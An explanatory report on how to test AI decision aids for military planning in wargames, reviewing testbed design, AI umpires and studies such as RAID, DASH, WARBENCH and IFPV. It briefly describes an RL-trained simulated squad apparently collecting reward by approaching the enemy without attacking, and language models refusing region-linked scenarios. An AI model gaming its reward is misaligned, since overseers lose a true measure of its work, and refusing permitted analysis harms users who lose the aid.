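Independent information about the situation seems more useful than the aid's explanation. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants worked with an aid that was 60 percent accurate in one phase. Information about the task environment helped them recognize when the aid was wrong and reduced over-reliance, without adding much workload. For the warehouse with a new civilian tenant, a copy of the lease would show the operator that the label was wrong, while the aid's explanation might only repeat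 the mistake.

Another approach is to make users think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs against simple explanations. Holbrook and colleagues report that the designs reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals, and suggest two versions for life-or-death decisions: requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Both take time, which a staff under missile attack may not have. *To Trust or to Think* also predicted that people would like the more demanding designs less.

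Displayed confidence also changes behavior, whether or not it is justified. West Point cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the source of advice as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the description gave cadets no information about its accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues treat the difference in switching as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

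In the field, a confidence score can lead officers to check the wrong cases. Suppose officers correct 60 percent of the errors that an aid marks as low-confidence but only 10 percent of those it marks as high-confidence. If 80 percent of errors in the developer's test are marked low-confidence, officers will correct half of all errors (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1). If the aid becomes overconfident on unfamiliar ground and marks only 20 percent of its errors as low-confidence, the same officers will correct 20 percent of all errors. Inserted-error trials should therefore include errors that the aid marks as high-confidence.

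## How a wargame testbed is built and run

A wargame testbed is a repeatable simulated conflict in which a decision aid, its users and an opponent act over several turns while testers record the results. Testers can use it to see how one mistake affects later decisions, which trials with inserted errors don't show because they score each judgment separately. For example, a launcher that the staff misses today may fire tomorrow, and the drones sent to find it will leave another road unwatched. Testers can run the same conflict with and without the aid, then jam the feeds and run it again.

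### One turn of the game

One turn might go as follows:

1. The testbed's software stores the true state of the battle. A launcher sits under trees, a dummy stands two kilometers away, and the staff has two drones and six missiles.
2. The software calculates what each sensor would pick up, then degrades it. Cloud hides the launcher from the satellite, jamming cuts the radio feed, and a drone films the dummy.
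3. The aid, which receives only these degraded observations, recommends striking the dummy.
4. The staff has ten minutes to accept the advice, reject it or send the drone back for another look. It orders the strike.
5. The enemy, who also has incomplete information, hears the drone and moves the real launcher into a barn.
6. The adjudicator decides what happens when the two sides' moves meet. The rules give the missile an 80 percent chance of hitting, and a random draw makes it a hit.
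7. The software updates the true state. The dummy is gone, the launcher is in the barn and five missiles remain.
8. The software logs every step, along with the times, the random draw and the version of each program.

The staff now believes it has destroyed a launcher and will plan the next turn accordingly. Testers can see from the log that the dummy fooled the aid and that the staff had time for a second look but didn't take it. If they knew only that the launcher survived, they couldn't tell whether the staff had fired at a dummy or had made a sound decision and the missile had missed.

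The easiest way to connect an aid to a simulator is to let the aid read the simulator's records, which skips the second step. The aid then gets the exact position of every launcher, so its score is not evidence of how it would perform with real sensors.

### Choosing an opponent

A scripted opponent follows a fixed list of moves, perhaps with a few branches such as "if the drone comes back, move the launcher". It plays the same way every time, so it's the easiest opponent for comparing results with and without the aid. But it can't detect that the aid ignores barns, and a developer who has seen the script can tune the aid to beat it.

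A human opponent might notice the barns by the third game. Human opponents are also slow and expensive, and they get better with practice. If the same officer plays the enemy in every game and the jammed games come last, the officer's improvement will look like an effect of the jamming.

Testers can also train an opponent by reinforcement learning, as the Go researchers did, letting it play thousands of games against a frozen copy of the aid. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but some will be in the simulator rather than the aid. For example, the opponent may learn that a launcher at the edge of the map can't be hit. Someone has to watch the games it wins and ask whether a real enemy could do the same.

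A language model can play the enemy without such training. It can read a scenario, choose moves and explain them in words, which suits games that involve threats or negotiation. But it may poorly imitate a real enemy's judgment. *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) discusses why AI models lean toward escalation when the stakes are open-ended. An opponent that escalates too readily would make an aid that always expects escalation look more accurate than it is.

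If both sides use the same model, the aid may predict the opponent well only because of that similarity. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, plans to use the same AI tools for the American and enemy sides, though he acknowledged that adversaries may think differently. Retired general David Deptula added that China hasn't recently fought a major regional conflict that the United States could observe, so testers have little to check a simulated Chinese commander against.

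Armed forces elsewhere face the same choice. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* lists an evaluation of an AI-powered adversary in a NATO Arctic wargame and an explanation of China's standards for "intelligent wargaming".

Testers can use more than one type of opponent. A human or trained opponent can first search for weaknesses, and testers can then freeze the best attack and use it as the opponent in the repeated comparison.

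### Deciding what happens

Prussian officers in the 1820s used tables and dice in their wargames to determine what a cannon did to a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgment because the rules were too slow. Modern handbooks still distinguish "rigid" adjudication by fixed rules from "free" adjudication by experts. In "semi-rigid" adjudication, the rules give a result that an umpire can change.

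Fixed rules are repeatable and easy to inspect, but they can't handle a move that their designer didn't foresee. A physics model, which is a more detailed set of rules, can calculate whether a missile has the range to reach the barn or whether a radar would detect the drone, but not whether the farmer will tell the enemy what he saw. An expert can judge that, but experts may disagree. Umpires, like judges who compare plans, shouldn't know which staff has the aid.

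Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar, calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because whoever decides the results controls what everyone else experiences. If the adjudicator gives drones a 90 percent chance of spotting a launcher in a barn, an aid that recommends drone searches will do well. If the chance is 10 percent, the same advice will waste the staff's time.

### How steady AI judges are

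Language models can now act as umpires too. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests how much their rulings depend on the procedure they follow. It uses 378 player actions from nine scripted games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Each player proposes an action and states its odds of success. The umpire converts the odds into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds.

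In one case, a player claimed that an action had a 60 percent chance of success. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll for the player's arguments, so a roll of 10 counted as 12 and the action succeeded. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could set its own target. It set the target at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

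Epstein ran each judge again on the same actions with the same dice and counted how many results changed.

| Method | Who sets the target | Changed on a rerun, Opus 5 | Changed on a rerun, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | 0% | 0% |
| Semi-rigid | The rulebook, with adjustments by the judge | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Free | The judge | 15.9% | 13.5% |

The zeros follow from the method, since applying a rulebook twice produces the same ruling and requires no judge. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Gemini as judge changed only about 3 percentage points more results than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. Choosing the best judge may therefore matter less than getting the procedure right.

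Epstein also had a panel of four AI judges rule on every action and took the median of their estimates. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, changing 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures. The number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so a tester who compared only the totals would have seen almost no difference.

Disagreement among the judges also didn't predict which results would change, and none of them answered "not sure" in 1,511 rulings.

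Some findings held up better than others when judges were rerun. One finding from the original games rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it appeared changed with every rerun. Another rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games in every reported run but one. Testers can count the rulings behind each finding in their own logs. If an aid's apparent advantage comes from a few rulings about one bridge, it might disappear under another umpire.

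The study measures consistency and can't show which rulings were right, because no human umpires ruled on the same actions. A judge who starts from the rulebook's number should be more consistent than one who starts without it, so only the size of the difference is informative. The games were not about combat, and Epstein was testing his own organization's software.

A judge who is inconsistent but unbiased can still hide an aid's effect. If a judge reversed 10 percent of mission results at random, true success rates of 50 and 65 percent would appear as 50 and 62 percent, and a 15-point benefit would shrink to 12. Epstein's remedy is to use fixed rules wherever possible, leave the rest to a judge, and report how much of the score depends on the judge. In the launcher game, the rules would cover fuel, range and hits, and the judge would handle the farmer.

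### Adding jamming, false reports and delay

Testers create contested conditions in the second step of the turn, between the true state and what the aid and staff receive. They can simulate jamming by deleting a share of the messages, but putting a jammer on the map with a position and a range is more realistic because the staff can then find it, destroy it and receive messages again.

Delays are easy to add and can cause large errors. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour and the report of its position arrives 15 minutes late, the launcher may be 10 kilometers from where the map shows it. Testers should keep the original times on some late reports and remove them from others, to see whether the aid treats old positions as current.

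Testers can also study the effect of missing data by running some games in which the screen shows that a feed has failed and others in which it does not. Comparing the results shows how much the warning helps. False reports, like inserted errors, should be believable but possible to expose, perhaps with a drone image of an empty field.

The staff without the aid must face the same interference as the staff with it. If testers jam only the feeds that go to the aid, they compare a staff in a contested battle with a staff in a normal one. They should also test several levels of interference and use the threat model to set the most severe, since any aid will fail if it receives nothing.

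Simulators are still weak at modeling the fog of war. The U.S. Air Force's *RFI* (2025), a request for information from companies, asked for software that could trace how jamming or malware reduces awareness, delays orders and holds up supplies. A year later, Niewood said the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for the American side. He suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help.

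### What to measure

Testers should define mission success in writing before the first game, for example as "destroy the launcher within six hours without hitting a listed civilian site". They should also count losses on both sides and among civilians, because a staff could win more often by accepting more deaths.

Testers should measure decision time from the first detection to the order, including any time the staff spends checking the aid's advice. A plan made quickly is of little use if nobody can carry it out, so testers also record plan feasibility, the share of plans that pass checks on fuel, ammunition and position. They should check each plan when the staff approves it, because the game may end before a problem such as an aircraft running out of fuel appears.

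Recovery from error is the measure that most needs a game of several turns. Testers record when a false belief enters the staff's picture of the battle and when the staff corrects it. The average correction time can mislead because it omits errors that are never corrected. Suppose staffs with the aid correct 60 of 100 errors after one turn and never correct the other 40, while staffs without it correct 90 after three turns and never correct the other 10. The average is then one turn with the aid and three without it, but staffs with the aid leave four times as many errors uncorrected.

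Testing five measures gives five chances to find an effect that isn't there. If the measures were independent and the aid had no effect on them, at least one would still appear significant at the usual 5 percent level about 23 percent of the time. Testers should therefore name the main measure in advance.

### An experiment with four cells

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* criticizes current experiments with AI in wargames as "weakly instrumented". The company, which sells AI to the military and so has an interest in more trials, wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without it. To learn whether interference reduces the aid's value, testers need to make that comparison under both uncontested and contested conditions, which gives four test cells.

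In an invented experiment, testers run 100 independent games in each cell and count the missions that succeed.

| Conditions | Without the aid | With the aid | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Contested | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

Interference costs the unaided staffs 10 points and the aided staffs 30. The aid's effect therefore falls by 20 points, from +15 to −5. To see how much of this could be chance, testers add up p(1 − p) for the four success rates p, divide by the number of games in each cell, and take the square root:

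standard error = √[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 100] ≈ 0.097

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 19 points, on each side of the estimate. The fall is probably real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 39 points.

The same method, applied to two cells at a time, gives an interval of about 2 to 28 points for the aid's benefit in normal conditions. In contested conditions, the interval is −18 to +8 points, so the observed effect of −5 points can't be distinguished from zero. The testers can conclude that interference reduced the aid's benefit, but not whether the aid is harmful or harmless under interference. They would need roughly 720 games in each contested cell to distinguish an observed effect of that size from zero.

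### Paired runs and practice

Testers can learn more from the same number of games by playing them in pairs, one with the aid and one without, using the same seed for both. A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" draws, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Both games in a pair therefore get the same weather and the same lucky shots, so more of the difference between their results comes from the aid.

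Suppose they pair each of the 100 contested games played with the aid with one played without it. In 25 pairs the mission succeeds both times, in 50 it fails both times, in 15 it succeeds only without the aid, and in 10 only with it. The success rates are still 40 percent without the aid and 35 percent with it, but the interval for the aid's effect narrows to about −15 to +5 points. If they also pair the normal games, and the mission succeeds only without the aid in 5 pairs and only with it in 20, the interval for the 20-point fall narrows from 1–39 points to about 6–34.

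Pairing can fail in an easily overlooked way when all events draw from one sequence of random numbers. If the aided staff fires one extra missile, the program uses one extra number, and every later event in that game gets a different number from the same event in the paired game. Programmers can prevent this by giving the weather, each sensor and each weapon its own sequence.

The two games will still diverge as the staffs make different choices. Epstein avoided this by keeping every action in its original order and changing only the ruling. He could then attribute each changed result to the judge, but he couldn't show how players would have responded. Testers of decision aids usually need to know how people respond, so they have to let the games diverge.

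A human staff that plays the same seed twice will remember where the launcher was, so testers can give each staff two scenarios of similar difficulty. Half the staffs use the aid in their first scenario, and the other half use it in their second. If every staff played first without the aid, and practice alone raised success by 10 points, a useless aid would seem to add 10 points. Varying the order cancels most of this practice effect, but a staff that learned a good search method from the aid may keep using it after the testers take the aid away.

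Repeated games by the same staff also provide less information than the same number of games by different staffs. If ten staffs play ten games each in one cell, and the correlation between results from the same staff is 0.1, the 100 games provide only about as much information as 53 independent ones. Recruiting more staffs would help more than asking the same ones to play again.

Software players make it practical to run a wargame many times. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, Chretien (2026) describes using AI-assisted coding to turn a military logistics game into a program he could run that many times. Such runs are useful for exploring the game's rules and the aid's weaknesses, but they can't show whether an officer would notice bad advice, because no people take part.

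### WarMatrix

WarMatrix is the US Air Force's new system for running wargames. The Air Force's November 2025 request to companies described simulations up to 10,000 times faster than real time, in which an AI agent would represent every entity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* instead describes the figure as up to 10,000 simulations for each decision. In April 2026, the Air Force said it did not intend to ask for formal proposals at that time.

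By then the U.S. Air Force had used an early version of WarMatrix in a two-week game that ended on March 27. According to the service's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part and played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours. Physics-based models informed the adjudication. The game produced advice for the service's leaders on future forces and concepts.

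*WarMatrix*, an undated U.S. Air Force slide deck, describes this first version in more detail. This version has a database of 22,000 platforms, checks whether plans are physically feasible, uses a military simulator called AFSIM to calculate the result of every engagement, and logs events. The slides also claim that it cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70 to 80 percent, but don't explain how this was measured.

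*US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) describes the March game as a move into operational use, but the slides list the first software release for winter 2026 and a second for spring 2027. Their roadmap runs to fiscal year 2032 and includes AI-generated courses of action, games between users and AI, and the electromagnetic spectrum, where jamming takes place. Who will adjudicate is also unsettled. In the Air Force's account of the March game, human judgment remains central, while a speaker at an event covered by DSEI, a defense trade show, said the service wants to automate adjudication instead of relying on human controllers.

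WarMatrix is so far a tool for running wargames faster, though it could become part of a testbed for decision aids. It already logs events and adjudicates repeatably, and the slides show Maven among the tools it might connect to. But the public accounts describe no game in which the Air Force ran the same scenario with and without an aid, or fed an aid jammed data.

### Ender's Foundry and AGAMOTTO

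Ender's Foundry is at an earlier stage. In January, the Department of War (2026) named it one of the "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy. The Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office describes it in one sentence as an effort to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback between simulation, development and operations. Neither document describes a working product.

The clearest piece of Ender's Foundry is DISCORD, which a DARPA solicitation describes as a 24-month effort to implement it. DARPA's *DISCORD* page describes a "tactics engine" that would use live sensor data and simulation to offer commanders a range of strategies. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation* gives July 9, 2026, as the deadline for proposals, so the work can hardly have produced much yet. If it succeeds, DISCORD will itself be a decision aid that needs testing.

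DIU's *All Players*, a 2026 Pentagon call for new simulation designs, states that the department can't yet rehearse and validate its war plans at the scale and speed it needs.

AGAMOTTO is a much smaller project, but it is more instructive because its failures are publicly documented. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point that connects a map application soldiers already use to a combat simulator. A squad leader would draw a route, watch a simulated squad follow it, and eventually ask the software for a better plan.

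A simple version of the first part works. A squad of about ten simulated soldiers can follow its planned route through a digital copy of a training village in California, but they can't take cover in buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead.

The second part doesn't work yet. Corbett used reinforcement learning to train a squad to destroy an enemy squad, with a six-hour limit on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. All five versions of the training he tried finished in under four hours, but none reached his standard for a successful attack. The squad trained with the version that had the highest average reward, 8.66, killed no enemies and lost no soldiers.

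Corbett thinks the squad settled too early on a mediocre strategy, and the reward system may explain why. Destroying the enemy earned 5 points, while each decision that brought the squad closer earned 0.002. Over a game of 5,000 steps, with one decision per step, a squad could collect up to 10 points just by approaching. If the squad was doing this, it had learned what the rewards encouraged, and a tester who looked only at the reward would have called it a success.

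Corbett plans to try training methods that start from the squad leader's own plan, and then run a study with real users. AGAMOTTO is therefore a proposed decision aid with a simulator inside it. Independent testers would have to judge its plans in a different simulator, because a plan that exploits a flaw in AGAMOTTO's own simulator would look just as good when they replayed it there.

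## What wargame experiments with decision aids have found

Experiments with AI planning aids go back at least to 2000, when the US Army tested whether officers could use one to plan a brigade battle. Since then, experimenters have asked experts to grade an aid's plans, played aids against human opponents and run plans through simulators. An aid can do well in one of these tests and badly in another, because a plan that experts rate highly may still fail against an opponent who reacts to it.

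### ICCES

A brigade staff usually needs several hours to turn a rough course of action into a detailed plan. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes ICCES, a set of linked tools meant to shorten this work. An officer sketched the course of action on one screen and built a written statement of it on another. A third tool, CADET, then turned both into a schedule of tasks. It chose routes, estimated fuel use and losses, predicted how the enemy would react and planned a response. The officers could edit the result.

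Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part over three days. After the officers had trained for four hours, the experimenters split them into two groups of four. One group planned by hand while the other used ICCES, and the next day the groups swapped methods and planned a similar battle. Each group had to produce three courses of action and a detailed schedule for the best one. The experiment therefore had four planning sessions, two with the aid and two without.

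Rasch and colleagues report a potential for dramatic time savings. They write that the experiment "dispelled concerns" that such tools would harm the creative side of command, but two sessions with each method are too few to support that conclusion. They acknowledge that they can't claim statistical relevance, partly because the swap introduced other influences, such as how much of the first day's training the second group remembered.

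One of their concerns was that an aid might make plans more predictable to the enemy. Nobody played the enemy, so the experiment couldn't show whether this happens. A better test would show an opponent several plans by the aid and several by a staff, then compare how well the opponent predicts the next plan of each kind.

The officers made only a few changes to the plans ICCES produced. Good plans could explain this, but so could automation bias. The experimenters would have had to insert errors into the plans to distinguish the two explanations.

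### Blind grading of CADET's plans

According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), CADET took about 20 seconds on a laptop to expand a handful of main tasks into as many as 500 detailed actions. The researchers also tested CADET on five scenarios from earlier military exercises, for which human staffs had already written plans. A retired officer used CADET to produce plans for the same scenarios, then edited them.

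The researchers redrew half of CADET's plans to look handmade and half of the human plans to look computer-made. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded four plans each without knowing which ones CADET had produced. They used a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical quality in current practice.

The human plans averaged 4.4 and CADET's averaged 4.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. Among the plans left in their original style, CADET's averaged 4.4 and the human ones 3.9. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET worked much faster "without loss of quality", but nine judges grading four plans each produced only 36 grades. If these grades were independent and split evenly between human and CADET plans, the true difference could plausibly range from 1.5 points in the humans' favor to 1.1 in CADET's, which is compatible with equal quality but also with a noticeable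 loss.

The evidence on speed is much stronger. A human plan took about 16 person-hours and a CADET plan about 0.4, a fortyfold difference that no plausible error in the experiment could account for.

The grades also partly reflected presentation. Some judges strongly disliked CADET's long schedules, apparently because they thought staff officers had wasted time on the detail. The judges only read the plans, so their grades don't measure how the plans would have fared against an enemy.

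### RAID against human opponents

*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) presents RAID, a DARPA program that began in 2004, as the next step after tools like CADET. RAID's software predicted an enemy's moves during street fighting and suggested how to respond. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the first two experiments, held in 2005.

In each game, a commander led 18 infantry teams and five armored vehicles through a simulated city against 20 teams of insurgents. Five experienced wargamers controlled the insurgents and could use any tactics they liked. The commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with four human experts who made the same kinds of predictions and recommendations. The order varied. The insurgent players didn't know whether the commander was using RAID or the experts, and said afterward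 that they couldn't tell.

The conditions made prediction easier. Both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit, and RAID had to predict only 30 minutes ahead. The game also paused every 15 minutes so that the commander could get an update.

The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games. If RAID and the experts had been equally good, the commander would still have scored higher with RAID in at least 11 pairs about 24 percent of the time. In the second experiment's nine pairs, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the experts. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81 percent, short of the usual 95. They also give a standard deviation of 10 points. If that describes the differences within pairs, RAID's true average effect could plausibly be between −4.5 and +11 points.

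Even a draw would have been useful, because a commander at this level doesn't normally have a staff of four during a battle. RAID was also clearly better at predicting where the insurgents would go. The experts' predictions were off by twice as much on average.

However, the scores are weak evidence of how officers would use RAID, because the experimenters required commanders to follow its general recommendations and deviate only as needed. They did this so that the results would reflect the software, but it gave commanders who spotted bad advice less freedom to reject it than they would have in war.

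RAID also estimated the insurgents' emotions. In one game it labeled a team near the commander's flank "cowardly", so he kept advancing and didn't reinforce the flank. The team never attacked. The experimenters had told some insurgent teams which emotions to act out, which let them check such labels. An enemy who knew about the feature could have a brave team act timidly until the commander left his flank open.

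The insurgents tried nine feints. RAID identified four and the experts identified three, a difference far too small to be meaningful. These counts also leave out false alarms.

### RAID when the enemy could hide

Later games did not give the commander perfect information. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes experiments of 20 to 30 games each, in which the commander typically knew the positions of only about 20 percent of the enemy at the start and then received partial and sometimes wrong reports. Five or six retired officers played the insurgents, who hid, set ambushes and used civilian spies.

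To measure how well RAID and the human staff located the insurgents, the researchers drew a circle around each estimated position. They enlarged all the circles together until half of the insurgents' real positions fell inside. A smaller final radius means a better estimate.

| | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of estimates had a radius of at most | 76 m | 115 m |
| Share of estimates with a radius of 50 m or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |

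This is better evidence for RAID than the narrow lead in the 2005 games, but the measure leaves out the half of the insurgents who are hardest to find. If an aid located ten of 20 teams perfectly and missed the other ten, its radius would be zero even if those ten were waiting in ambush. The timing may also have favored RAID. The researchers logged its estimates every minute, while the staff produced new ones about every 15 minutes and had to enter them in a data-collection tool. Some of the staff's error may have come from positions that were correct when they began entering them.

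Kott and Milks argue that testers should compare an aid with human experts who receive the same information, instead of only measuring how far it is from the truth. An enemy who hides well will make any aid look bad, but will make the experts look bad too. If S is the true situation, S′ the aid's estimate and S″ the experts' estimate, the aid passes when

P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

where θ is the probability that the tester requires. In words, the aid has to be closer to the truth than the experts are, often enough.

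The argument relies on an assumption that deception affects the aid and the experts about equally. Kott and Milks suppose that the two estimates always stay within some small distance ε of each other. The two errors then can't differ by more than ε either, however clever the deception, because

| |S − S′| − |S − S″| | ≤ |S′ − S″| < ε

An enemy who studies the aid will look for tricks that fool it but not a person, such as a camouflage net pattern that an image recognizer misreads. The Go program that beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs did something similar. Comparing the aid with experts is therefore useful when the enemy is trying to fool everyone, but may badly overrate the aid when the enemy is targeting it specifically.

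The Army later tried RAID in live exercises, where a company commander used it from a vehicle. Kott and Milks don't report how accurate it was in those exercises.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force's DASH experiments compare AI tools with military planners. The published figures look inconsistent because they come from different experiments. RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) covers DASH-2, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* covers DASH-3.

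| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan courses of action involving several services |
| Speed of the AI tools | 16 times faster than people | Up to 90% faster |
| Quality of their output | Error rates comparable to people's | 97% workable for the best tools, 48% for people |

The two speeds may be closer than they look. People took about 19 minutes in DASH-3, according to Breaking Defense (2026), which cites an official Air Force article. The fastest tools took about two minutes, making them ten times as fast, if "90 percent faster" means 90 percent less time, or about ten minutes if it means 90 percent more plans per hour.

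In DASH-2, the tools produced 30 times as many solutions as people in an hour. Two companies alone generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review one problem's solutions, which would cancel the gain in speed. In practice the officer would look at the first few, so the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of solutions.

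The 97 percent in DASH-3 is the result for the best of several tools, and picking the winner after the test exaggerates its quality. Suppose five tools each produce 30 plans, and every plan has an 85 percent chance of being workable. The top scorer would average about 92 percent by chance alone. Testers can avoid this by choosing the best tool in one set of scenarios and reporting its score in another.

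The planners' 48 percent may also be unusually low, because Air Force training doesn't typically cover scenarios like the one in DASH-3. That figure is probably a fair estimate of how officers perform on unfamiliar problems, where they may need an aid most, but the tools' lead could be much smaller in routine work.

Whether a plan is workable is also a matter of judgment. The figures come from the Air Force, which ran the experiment. They would be most convincing if the judges, like those in the CADET test, didn't know which plans came from software.

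Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, said the team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3. In other Air Force tests, experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors, according to Breaking Defense, and officials have acknowledged that some AI-generated plans weren't viable, such as those that ignored the weather. These results can all be true, since the tools and tasks differed. Even if 97 percent of options were viable, a list of 300 would contain about nine unworkable ones.

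Neither DASH result measures how often the plans would have beaten an enemy, since a workable plan can still do exactly what the enemy expects.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested language models in simulated political and military crises, where the main question is how far to escalate. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions. Those choices also varied by model and by whether the model decided directly or first simulated a discussion among the players.

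Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested how consistent such advice is by letting five models answer in their own words and measuring how much the meaning of the answers varied. All five gave inconsistent recommendations. For most of them, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the models' built-in randomness did. An officer who asks the same question in two ways might get two different plans.

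Both studies used models from before 2025, so their results are outdated as a measure of what current models can do. Their methods are still useful, and a tester can repeat the rewording test on any new model in an afternoon.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models in simulated nuclear crises and reports that they reasoned in sophisticated ways. Playing a leader well doesn't necessarily make a model a good adviser, because an adviser has to make the gaps in its knowledge clear to a human leader, who has to notice when its advice is wrong.

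### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public test of language models under poor information. Nine models each recommended a course of action for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Three other language model instances graded the answers using checklists written by experts in military law. The main score runs from 0 to 1 and covers the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of friendly troops.

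Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with complete information, averaging 0.84. It scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities. The smallest models, which can run on a laptop, averaged about 0.2.

The researchers then removed sentences at random from each scenario. Opus 4.6's score fell only to 0.82 with 20 percent of the information missing and to 0.74 with 40 percent, but to 0.52 with 60 percent. Replacing 40 percent of the information with contradictory reports lowered the score more than removing the same share, to 0.48. Because the replacement also removes true information, the extra drop of 0.26 roughly measures the harm done by the false reports themselves.

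Li and colleagues found that the models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification when information was missing. They often relied on whatever information remained, such as a simple comparison of troop numbers. When reports contradicted each other, the models tended to pick one and ignore the other. In the case of the missile launcher, a model could confidently recommend a single strike even though two equally credible reports put the launcher in different towns.

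A second stress condition was limited hardware. Engineers can shrink a model to fit a small computer by storing its internal numbers less precisely. When the researchers reduced the small models from 16 bits per number to 4, the score of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini fell from 0.22 to 0.12. Legal compliance fell even further, with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B giving lawful recommendations in 31 percent of cases before and 7.5 percent after. A tester who approves a full-size model should therefore test the compressed version separately before soldiers use it in the field.

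Asking models to reason step by step raised the average score by 0.02 and legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points. These gains are modest, although Li and colleagues call the safeguard "highly effective."

Some models also refused to answer, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro refusing 18.4 percent of the scenarios. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused scenarios set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A staff that relied on such a model could lose its decision aid because the war moved to another region.

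The grading is the study's main weakness. The three judges, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested, and they finished first, second and fourth. They may have been better planners, preferred answers like their own, or both. When the researchers compared AI judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, the two agreed on legal violations 89 percent of the time with the checklists and 71 percent without them. That supports the legal scores more than the tactical ones.

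There is also no human comparison. A staff that lost 60 percent of its information would do worse too, so a score of 0.52 doesn't show whether an officer would be better off without the aid. The researchers chose the missing and false information at random, while an enemy would pick the few reports that matter most. The 40 percent condition may therefore involve more missing and false information than a real attack would, but with much less careful targeting.

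### IFPV

A Chinese system called IFPV writes plans and then tests them against a simulated enemy. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), mostly from Zhengzhou University, divided the planning among several AI agents. One looks for routes, another estimates the likely success and losses on each, and a third coordinates bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker sends back any plan that breaks a limit, such as one on ammunition.

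The simulator then flies the plan against air defenses around a command center. The aircraft can't deviate from the plan, so the result depends on the plan and not on later improvisation. The defenders adapt by using a language model that the researchers trained on simulator records to predict where the aircraft will go next, with extra weight on the bombers.

The researchers also tested other language models' plans against two simpler defenders, one that followed fixed rules and one controlled by GLM-5, a general-purpose language model. The table shows how often the plans succeeded in the easier scenarios.

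| Plans written by | Fixed-rule defender | GLM-5 as defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 6.7% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 100% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 44.0% |

Qwen's plans look very poor against an opponent that follows fixed rules and quite good against GLM-5. A developer could therefore get a high score by choosing a weak opponent, and a language model may be a weak opponent even if it sounds like a capable enemy.

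IFPV's headline result depends on the choice of defender. Huang and colleagues report that, against the fixed-rule defender, IFPV's plans succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single language model that writes the whole plan at once. This is a relative increase of 19.4 percent. Against the trained defender, IFPV's plans succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Gemini's, the next best.

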